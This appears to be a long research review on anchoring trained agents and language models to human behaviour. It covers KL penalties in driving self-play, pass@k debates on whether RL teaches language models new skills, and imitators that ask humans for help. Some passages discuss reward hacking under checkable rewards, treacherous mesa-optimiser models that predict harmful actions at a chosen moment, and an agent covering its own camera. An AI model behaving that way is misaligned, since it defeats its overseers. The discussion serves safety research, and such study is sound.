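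If the payoff is the chance of winning and λ is 0.01, staying close to human play lowers that chance by at most 0.7 percentage points compared with a move that people play half the time. The limit is 9.2 points for a move that people play one time in 10,000, and 46 points for a ten-step plan in which people would take each step one time in 100. The penalty therefore lowers the chance of winning only slightly when people already use a good strategy, but it can lower it a lot when they hardly ever use the best one.

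This calculation assumes that the good actions are already known, but human data can also help an agent discover them. AlphaStar, a program that reached expert level in the war game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human players and then improved through self-play, with a KL penalty for diverging from the imitator. Jacob and colleagues quote the reason for the penalty: "to aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity".

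Staying close to human play could plausibly speed up improvement in a long game, because an imitator that often gets single steps right will find a long plan far sooner than random play would. A penalty for departing from human play can also keep the agent practising a range of human plans after it has found one that wins. But a stated purpose is not evidence that the penalty speeds up improvement. AlphaGo Zero found strong strategies from a random start, though its search could rely on the exact rules of Go.

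### Half an hour of human driving

In driving, a strange action can injure someone. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained agents to drive in nine-second simulated scenes built from recordings of real traffic. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. During training, copies of the same policy controlled every road user.

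One version of the agent learned from this reward alone, while another also had a KL penalty for deviating from an imitator of human drivers. The imitator learned from only 30 minutes of human driving, recorded in 200 scenes. Each agent practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving.

The researchers then placed the agent in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes where all other road users followed their recorded paths. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. They also tested SMART, an imitation model trained on the full 52-day dataset. SMART's developers had trained it further on its own simulated driving to keep it close to the human paths, so it is not a pure imitator of recordings.

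| Agent | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
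| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of data, the penalty cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The remaining collisions were also milder. By the researchers' figures, about 50 of the unpenalised agent's at-fault collisions changed its speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with about one for a penalised agent.

However, the agent with 30 minutes of data left the road more than twice as often as the unpenalised agent, and the two arrived without any failure equally often. This small amount of human data changed the kinds of mistakes the agent made more than their number. It is hard to tell how much the extra road departures matter, because the simulator counts every crossing of a road edge equally, whether the car clips a kerb or drives into a ditch.

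The recordings may explain some of the extra off-road events. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own paths, the simulator counted 0.8% of them as leaving the road. The figure rose to 1.2% after they rounded the drivers' actions to the steps the simulator allows.

Agents trained with and without the penalty learned to reach their destinations about equally well. Without the penalty, the KL divergence from the imitator rose throughout training, while with the penalty it stayed low. Many different ways of driving earn about the same reward, so an agent can drift far from human habits without gaining much. The penalised agent left larger gaps and gave way at junctions, and this more human driving made it slower. It took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for the unpenalised agent.

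The penalty is less protective than the low divergence might suggest, because it uses KL(imitator‖agent). In this direction, the divergence barely increases when the agent occasionally makes a manoeuvre that no person would make. The point the agent loses for crashing is still the main deterrent to rare, dangerous manoeuvres.

### How well the imitator has to fit

The same experiment varied how well the imitator fitted human driving, so it is relevant to Marks's suggestion that a worse fit could speed up improvement. The imitator's prediction loss on unfamiliar scenes fell from 15.7 with ten minutes of data to 5.3 with 30 minutes, 1.6 with three hours and 1.3 with 30 hours.

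The worst imitator, trained on only ten minutes of data, produced the worst penalised agent, which had more collisions in total and arrived safely less often than the agent without human data. With more than 30 minutes of data, the imitator fit the human data much better, but the agent improved only slightly. The 30-minute imitator arrived without a failure in just 37% of scenes when it drove alone, but reward training corrected most of its mistakes.

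These results give no sign that poor imitation helps an agent improve. They do not directly test Marks's claim, because the agents started from random behaviour rather than from the imitator, and the researchers measured ordinary driving skill rather than new strategies.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) found a similar pattern in an earlier study, *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, which also used 30 minutes of human driving but trained the agents on only 200 scenes. The figures below are for an agent controlling one randomly chosen car among recorded traffic, in scenes it had not trained on.

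| Agent | Reached its goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play only | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The penalty for diverging from the imitator nearly halved collisions but again increased off-road events. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that a stronger penalty led to more of these events, which they attributed to the agent copying some of the imitator's bad actions. Their KL curves also resembled the later ones. Divergence kept growing without the penalty, although rewards rose similarly with and without it.

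In both studies the penalty improved one kind of safety and worsened another. *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety* (2022) also reports a conflict, between imitating human drivers and driving safely at junctions and roundabouts, and describes a training method that improved both.

### Driving among other people

A driver's safety depends on what other drivers expect. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that self-play gives an agent no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. Copies of one policy can also pass much closer together than people would find comfortable, because each copy has adapted to how the others react. These habits work among copies but can fail when the agent drives among people.

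If driving on the left and driving on the right earn the same reward in self-play, even a tiny KL penalty favours the side that people use. This may be why half an hour of human data was enough. The data only had to show which of several equally good conventions people follow, not teach the agent to drive.

A Go player gains when the opponent fails to foresee a move, but if a car does something that the next driver fails to foresee, both drivers may be hurt. Acting like a human makes an agent easier to predict, which is a disadvantage in a contest but can prevent accidents on the road.

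Tests on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths fit this explanation. Among recorded human traffic, 30 minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%. Among simple programmed drivers that react to the car ahead, the reduction was smaller, from 3.8% to 2.8%. Human habits should help most among humans, so this difference is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance. SMART's at-fault collision rate among recorded traffic was 2.7%, so the penalised agent no longer had a clear advantage over it in these difficult scenes.

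Recorded drivers are an imperfect test of predictability because they cannot respond to the agent. They left room for the person who originally drove the agent's car. If the agent reaches a junction two seconds earlier than that person did, a recorded car may block its way when a real driver would have braked. The test therefore favours an agent that drives at a human pace, and it cannot show whether real drivers would find the agent easier to predict.

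Agents can also learn to fit in with people without copying them. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents among recorded traffic, and these caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of such scenes, fewer than the agents that learned from self-play with a penalty. But their rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves, so they had adapted to one kind of traffic. A car also has to drive competently as well as like a person. SMART drove more like people than any of the self-play agents on a standard measure of realism, yet it had more at-fault collisions than the agent with 30 minutes of data.

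A trade-off is likely to return when a car can do something useful that no human driver could. For example, a car that detects a hazard sooner than a person would might brake when the driver behind sees no reason to. Braking early could avoid one collision but cause another from behind, which the measure of at-fault collisions would not count. Copying human timing would make the car easier to follow but lose the benefit of detecting the hazard sooner. The best choice depends on how close the driver behind is, so it can't be determined from the car's skill or its similarity to human drivers alone.

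## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond their pretraining

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, so none of its strategies came from human games. A language model usually starts reinforcement learning from a base policy trained to predict text, most of which people wrote. Reinforcement learning might teach the model new ways to solve problems, or it might only make the model more reliable at what it could already do. In the second case, human text limits what the model can discover, however far training moves it from the base policy.

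Most research on this question uses checkable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is right or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Training makes successful attempts more likely and failures less likely. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution, but training also strengthens reward hacking when the program fails to detect it.

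Accuracy on a single attempt cannot show whether an ability is new, because the base model may have it but rarely use it. Researchers therefore compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning, with k in the hundreds. If the base model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts, they count it as already able to solve that problem.

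Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After training, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Training has almost tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

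### Gains that disappear with more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. It compares how models of 7 to 32 billion parameters performed on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

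Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's correct answers. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school word problems, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME problems, the figures were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. The samples are small, but they show that the base model was often reasoning correctly.

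Yue and colleagues also argued that the base model could already have produced the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives each token of a text a high probability. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. This evidence is weaker, because perplexity averages over the whole text. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one step with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. A solution can therefore have low perplexity even if it depends on a step that the base model would almost never produce.

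Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted. A network of this size could therefore learn to solve more problems than the base model did, but reinforcement learning had not found solutions to those additional problems.

### Solutions that the model never samples

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gave a theoretical reason for such a limit. The model learns from its own attempts, so training cannot reward a solution that never appears among them. An earlier version of the paper stated the theorem that a solution with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after training. Real language models give every text some probability, so Wu and colleagues extended the argument to solutions too rare to appear in practice, such as those with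 a probability below one in 10,000.

The argument is strongest for a problem considered alone. A network uses the same parameters for every problem, so a success on one can make an unseen solution to another more likely. Making wrong attempts less likely also shifts probability to answers the model has not yet tried.

Wu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after 300 steps of reinforcement learning with the DAPO method, using tests that included 675 olympiad problems. After training, the model could solve 5 olympiad problems that it couldn't solve before, but it could no longer solve 61 others, so its pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

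The developers of another model, ProRL, had argued that results like these reflect the choice of tasks and the length of training. They trained for much longer than usual and periodically replaced the anchor of their KL penalty with a recent version of the policy. As Wu and colleagues summarise the argument, earlier studies concentrated on mathematics, where base models may already have had too much training. ProRL's developers reported marked improvements, even at large k, on logic puzzles and other tasks that the base model did badly.

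Wu and colleagues then tested a later version, ProRL-v2, and found that it had gained 48 questions and lost 175. Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 256 attempts on average, a test with 256 attempts will miss it 37% of the time. A comparison of two equally good models would therefore count this question as gained 23% of the time and lost equally often. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the excess of losses is probably real. But ProRL-v2 could still have made real gains on tasks where the base model was weak.

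*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and then, if it continues long enough, widens it. In the 300-step run, the order was reversed on two benchmarks, with a small net gain partway through and a net loss at the end, although a much longer run might have recovered.

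### Training on problems the model can already solve

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a simpler explanation for the losses. Training typically samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's chance of success is probably somewhere near 1/8, and its pass@256 on that problem is

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1

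Further training on this problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it makes the model's solutions less varied. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The researchers also trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With no successes to copy, training could only make the failed attempts less likely, yet the model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is direct evidence that a model can make progress on problems without first sampling their solutions.

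Chen, Zheng and colleagues built a training method that concentrates on unsolved problems, but its gains over the base model were modest. At 256 attempts, it matched the base model's 78.5% on one benchmark and raised the score on another from 80.9% to 81.1%. On AIME 2025 the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. The experiment refutes the inference that a falling pass@k means a model has learned nothing new, but it does not show that current training discovers much.

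### Combining known skills

A model could also go beyond its pretraining by combining skills it has only used separately. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a language model made-up functions that transform strings of letters. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including some of more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Training the model to predict the same data token by token had none of these effects.

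In a summary of their work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excel at those functions but not at combining them. They also argue that studies find no new abilities when they test tasks on which the base model already has a decent pass@k.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, reached a different conclusion about single skills. They trained models only on single operations in four algebraic systems, one of them based on the Rubik's cube, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96. The models got worse at some individual skills during training.

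They explain this with the same arithmetic that makes a ten-step plan hard to find without feedback on each step. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem on 0.24% of attempts. Raising each step to 70% increases this to 16.8%. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the test allows, because the original model would have about a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts and a 92% chance within 1,024. With ten steps, its chance within 1,024 attempts is only 0.6%, while the improved model succeeds on 2.8% of single attempts. Using familiar steps more reliably can therefore produce solutions that the original model would be very unlikely to find in any realistic number of attempts.

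This works when the model already knows which step comes next. Results are worse when it has to work out how skills fit together. On the mathematics problems in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two skills almost always failed when a solution needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more success with programs that simulate moving objects, and suggests that those tasks only require joining pieces of code, whereas the *OMEGA* problems require new steps of reasoning. Both papers report success rates near zero on most problems that needed a completely different kind of solution.

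Reinforcement learning can work much better when the model has already seen a few examples that combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems before reinforcement learning went on to solve problems with three to five parts, while a model that knew the same skills but had seen no combined examples did not improve. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports success rates below 3% when reinforcement learning started on chains of four string functions without such examples. After preliminary training on combined examples, the model solved about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 50%.

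*Select and Improve* notes that its result conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success to get started. If a model already solves some two-part problems, rewards can strengthen whatever worked, but if it solves none, almost every attempt receives the same reward of zero.

Reinforcement learning may be able to take a model beyond its pretraining if the model occasionally succeeds on easier versions of a task. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested an image-reading model on mazes. The base model never solved the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns and could follow routes of about six steps, up from two. It still struggled with much longer routes.

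### Shortcuts in an invented grammar

These experiments leave some doubt about what the base model already knew, because few researchers can search all of a large model's training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented grammar with 20 symbols.

The grammar's rules allow certain symbols to expand into strings. For example, a can become qs, q can become nd and s can become iq. Each rule also works in reverse, so nd can contract to q. The pretraining data were random sequences of single expansions and contractions. The model then had to contract a long string to a single symbol, as in

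ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The reward was 1 if the output had the right format and ended in the right symbol, and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on whether each rewrite followed the rules. The model had 256 tokens for its answer. A step-by-step solution fitted within this limit for level 1 problems, but was one to four steps too long for problems at levels 2 to 5.

Abdulsalam and colleagues first measured how many of 80 unfamiliar problems, 16 at each level, the pretrained model could solve with repeated attempts.

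| Attempts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.25% |
| 256 | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 13.75% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |

At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model did not succeed once in about 33,000 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts, although that training had included only levels 1 to 3.

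The model did this by learning shortcuts. One kind, a macro, combines successive contractions, such as going directly from qiq to a. Another kind performs independent contractions at once, such as going from ndiq to qs. Neither appeared in the pretraining data. The model first became better at single contractions. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about 12,500. By the end, the model had already used most of its macros at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a set of reusable methods.

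The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can create a strategy that is absent from the training data and almost never appears in the base model's output. But the strategy is new only in a limited sense. The hard levels were hard because of the token limit, and the pretrained model might have solved some of them with ordinary steps if allowed a longer answer. Each macro also has the same effect as a series of known rules.

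The shortcuts appeared earlier and more often when the pretraining data contained more contractions, and more of them in a row. Abdulsalam and colleagues then made a dataset with as many contractions as one of the successful versions but fewer long runs of them. Reinforcement learning on a model pretrained on this dataset produced few shortcuts. Data that show how steps follow one another may therefore do more to help a model discover new strategies than data that show only individual steps.

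### Why copying successes was not enough

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model makes several attempts and learns to imitate only the successful ones. Both methods used the same problems, reward and KL penalty. Rejection fine-tuning resembles the online decision transformer, which also improves by imitating its own best episodes.

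Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, especially on easier problems, but then stalled. Reinforcement learning overtook it and kept improving, with the largest advantage at the hardest levels. Rejection fine-tuning explored enough to produce many shortcuts, but it fell behind because most of them broke the rules of the grammar.

An attempt can succeed despite containing an invalid rewrite, and rejection fine-tuning then imitates the whole attempt, including the mistake. The reinforcement-learning method also learns from failures. For each problem it compares four attempts, and it strengthens a feature roughly in proportion to

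(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature)

Suppose two attempts succeed and two fail. If an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the fraction of successes containing it minus the fraction of failures containing it is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so reinforcement learning makes it less common. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the successes, half of which contain the shortcut, so the model learns to copy it. If a valid shortcut appears in both successes and neither failure, both methods strengthen it.

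This filter removes invalid moves only if they tend to lead to failure, so the advantage over imitation is in finding whatever is rewarded.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the reinforcement-learning experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with about 4 billion parameters. The task was to simplify logic circuits within 128 tokens. To prevent the model from relying on what it knew about logic, they replaced the names of the operations with meaningless symbols. They then taught it to remove one component at a time, without showing it any of the shortcuts they planned to look for.

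Reinforcement learning therefore started from this fine-tuned version. It solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts. An exact check confirmed that every step in these solutions was valid.

The model learned general operations, but they extended only to similar cases. Training had required two kinds of shortcut, and the model applied both correctly in all 42 test circuits where they were relevant, with different variable names each time. It also applied a closely related shortcut, which training had never required, in 7 of 9 circuits. But it never used a fourth shortcut, which had a different structure, in 11 opportunities.

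### Departure without novelty

These experiments reward the model for finding something it rarely did before. Training can also move a policy far from its base model without producing anything new. Suppose a base model writes ten kinds of story equally often, and training makes it always write one of them. The KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, even though the base model already wrote that kind of story. If training instead raises the probability of a discovery from one in a million to 10%, and leaves the relative proportions of all other outputs unchanged, the divergence is smaller, at about 1.06 nats.

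Training on human preferences can cause this kind of narrowing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which such training reduced the variety of a model's outputs. If raters slightly prefer one style and the KL penalty is weak, the model may use that style almost every time.

More recent measurements show a similar effect with checkable rewards. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from several models and found that the answers' entropy, a measure of their variety, fell in every comparison.

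| Model | Accuracy before → after | Entropy of final answers | Entropy of each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 54.5% → 65.4% | 1.30 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 1.61 → 0.61 | 0.18 → 0.29 |

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.61 corresponds to five equally common answers and 0.61 to fewer than two. Part of this reduction is desirable, because each question has one right answer and the measure also includes wrong ones. But both models became less predictable from token to token while their final answers became less varied. A developer who saw only the higher token entropy might wrongly conclude that the models were exploring more widely.

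Keeping the policy close to its base does not necessarily preserve variety. Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 and found that pass@1 was similar to training without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. The penalty gives little protection because of the direction in which it measures divergence. If a policy drops a solution that the base model used 1% of the time and keeps everything else in proportion, its divergence from the base is only about 0.01 nats. This does not explain why pass@128 was lower with the penalty than without it, and the result comes from a single comparison.

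A penalty this weak may not prevent new strategies either. Abdulsalam and colleagues used the same coefficient, with the pretrained model as a fixed anchor, and their model still learned its shortcuts. By a rough calculation that ignores how the method rescales rewards, raising a solution's probability from one in a million to certainty adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence, which reduces a reward of 1 by only 0.014. A harmful strategy that earned the same reward would be penalised just as little. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can discover new strategies under a permanent KL penalty, but it doesn't show that an agent can do so under a penalty strong enough to provide much safety.

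### Proofs that nobody had found

The experiments above use fairly small models and problems that people can already solve. However, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture while it was still an open problem. No human text could have contained this proof, so the model was not limited to the best solution in the human data.

The proof, like the shortcuts in the grammar, combined things that were already known, but choosing the right ideas from all of mathematics is far harder than merging two neighbouring steps. The result does not show how much human text and reward training each contributed to the proof. To find out, researchers would have to sample the pretrained version of the model many times on the same problem, which outsiders cannot do because the model is internal.

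By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Problems with quick checks are well suited to machine search, because neither a person nor a program has to judge whether a promising idea is good. Blind search would probably have failed here, so something in the model's training or its users' guidance must have directed it towards the right candidates.

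In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, where quality is harder to check. All six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

This could mean that human data still limit the models' ideas, or that training has rewarded good research too little. The proofs make it unlikely that the models cannot go beyond human work at all. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with this bias would be a poor judge of its own research, so developers could not simply use its ratings as the missing reward.

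## Agents that defer to people in unfamiliar situations

If a developer cannot rely on a model to judge its own new ideas, a person can take over when the model encounters an unfamiliar situation. DAgger keeps a demonstrator involved throughout training. To take up less of people's time, an agent has to decide for itself when to ask for help.

### An imitator that underestimates

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when its models of the demonstrator make different predictions. Like an ordinary Bayesian imitator, it gives more weight to models that fit the demonstrator's past choices. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model gives it, whereas the ordinary imitator averages the models' predictions. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the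 remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose a robot carrying a tray finds water on the floor next to the vase and has two equally plausible models of what a person would do.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Ordinary imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Go round the vase | 30% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Brush past the vase | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
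| Ask the person | – | – | – | 50% |

If model A is right, a person would never brush past the vase here. The ordinary imitator brushes past it 10% of the time, and the pessimistic one never does. In a familiar corridor where both models gave the same probabilities, the pessimistic imitator would never ask a person for help, however much people's choices varied.

The imitator ranks the models by weight to decide which are still plausible. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. Only the person's choices change the weights. If model A is right and α is 0.001, the imitator drops model B after about ten requests, and the robot then handles wet floors alone.

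As long as the true model stays among the plausible ones, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the person would. The probability that the true model always stays among them is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million, an α of one in 100 million makes this probability at least 99%.

### Requests become rare

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if the probability of a request at each step is cubed and the cubes are added up over unlimited time, the expected total is at most

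s = n · (24/w + 12) / α³

where n is the number of possible actions. The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, a request probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem. It would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and about 63,000 in the first billion.

In one experiment, the imitator learned from an employee of a made-up travel agency who chooses restaurant features, such as a Michelin star, for three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly do not match their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the employee for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked about 4% of the time when there was a choice to make. If all the models started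 with equal weight, s would be about 10⁵⁰, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how often a real agent would ask.

A further theorem covers events that would have been unlikely if the person had acted throughout. It is needed because requests give the person extra choices, which can change how often things happen overall. If model A is right, the robot goes round the vase 30% of the time by itself and another 15% after asking, compared with the person's 30%. If the person would cause an event with a very small probability p over t steps, the imitator's probability of causing it is at most roughly

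t² · s / (ln(1/p))³

This applies while the true model stays plausible, and only if the environment responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Even with the smallest possible s, the full formula gives no protection over 100 steps unless p is below about 10⁻³⁹.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the imitator's set of models must include the true one, which is often unrealistic, and that someone must estimate w to choose α.

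### Models that wait to betray

The post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced this work, presents the imitator as a protection against mesa-optimisers. Suppose one of the models predicts the person perfectly for years, then predicts a harmful action at a time it has selected. If the true model gives that action zero probability, the imitator does too, and it asks the person what to do instead. The person's answer shows that the other model's prediction was wrong.

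Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the imitator could need to make far too many requests. If a million false models each choose a different moment to betray, it may have to ask a million times. If the true model takes 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models with more initial weight than the true one. Michael Cohen replied that early observations would eliminate many false models at once. He added that treacherous models would have no incentive to spread out their betrayals, so one request could expose many of them.

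Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, sketched a rule that needs fewer requests for help when the person always makes the same choice in the same situation. With two possible actions, the imitator acts alone if the models favouring one action outweigh the rest by more than the total weight of all treacherous models, or if every remaining model agrees. If the treacherous models' total weight is one in 1,000 and the true model's weight is one in a million, the rule needs roughly 1,000 requests instead of a million. Christiano thought the ratio of these two weights might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also asked whether it would be safe for many systems to stop and wait for help at once.

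### A safer anchor

With an ordinary imitator as the anchor of a KL penalty, an agent can exploit the small probabilities that the imitator gives to things no person would do. Cohen and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator as the anchor instead. Let H(a) be the person's probability of an action and M(a) the pessimistic imitator's. While the true model stays plausible, M(a) ≤ H(a) for every action, so for any policy P

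KL(P‖M) = Σₐ P(a) · ln(P(a)/M(a)) ≥ Σₐ P(a) · ln(P(a)/H(a)) = KL(P‖H)

Limiting the agent's distance from the imitator therefore also limits its distance from the person, even though nobody can measure that distance. On the wet floor, a robot that always brushes past the vase is only 2.3 nats from the ordinary imitator but infinitely far from the pessimistic one.

The agent must also be free to ask for help. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities on the wet floor add up to only 50%, so a policy that always acts alone is at least ln 2 (about 0.69) nats away from it. Fourteen such decisions would use up almost all of a 10-nat limit. If the plausible models had no action in common, every policy that acted alone would be infinitely far away.

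### Golden Handcuffs

Unlike the pessimistic imitator, which asks when it is unsure what a person would do, the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) asks when it is unsure what will happen. It seeks reward and does not have to act like a person in situations it knows well. Real rewards are between 0 and 1, but the designers make the agent believe that they could be as low as −L, a large loss. An agent used to high rewards then has little to gain from trying something new and believes it could lose a lot.

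One or more trusted mentors, who may be people or AI systems, stand ready to take over. Unless a mentor is already partway through a turn, the program does the following at each step t:

1. It calculates the agent's expected value, an average of future rewards that gives more weight to earlier ones. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
2. With probability 1/t^(1/3), whatever the expected value, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer turn, so that the agent can learn from it. These turns become less frequent but longer.
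3. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever from now on, its expected value is at most

(1 − p) · 1 − p · L = 1 − (L + 1) · p

This is −1 or lower when p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, the agent calls a mentor if the chance of permanent disaster is 0.2% or higher.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time. The number of steps at which it falls noticeably short grows slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. When T is a billion, T^(2/3) is a million, or 0.1% of the steps, but the actual number of steps where the agent falls short also depends on constants that may be large.

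Mentors are needed less and less, but the decline is slow. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, the learning turns take up about 70% of the time around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion. The expected number of safety calls over the agent's whole life is at most

L · (steps it looks ahead) · ln(1/w)

where w is now the weight that the agent initially gave to the true environment. With L = 999, 100 steps and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 7 million calls.

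### Letting a mentor go first

The agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe. In some of these, the reward drops to −L forever once a particular event E happens. If E has never happened, the agent has no evidence against these environments. The same reasoning undermined the ordinary KL penalty, but here it makes the agent cautious.

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

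L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent never triggers E before a mentor does. If E is "the robot covers its own camera" and no mentor has ever done this, the agent will not do it either. A larger L requires more precedents. When L is 1,000 times this minimum, mentors must have covered the camera at least 36 times before the agent could.

Each extra bit in the description of E doubles both the L required and the limit on safety calls. If recognising E took 100 characters of ordinary code, or 800 bits, L would have to be more than 10²⁴⁰. So in practice, the guarantee can cover only very simple events.

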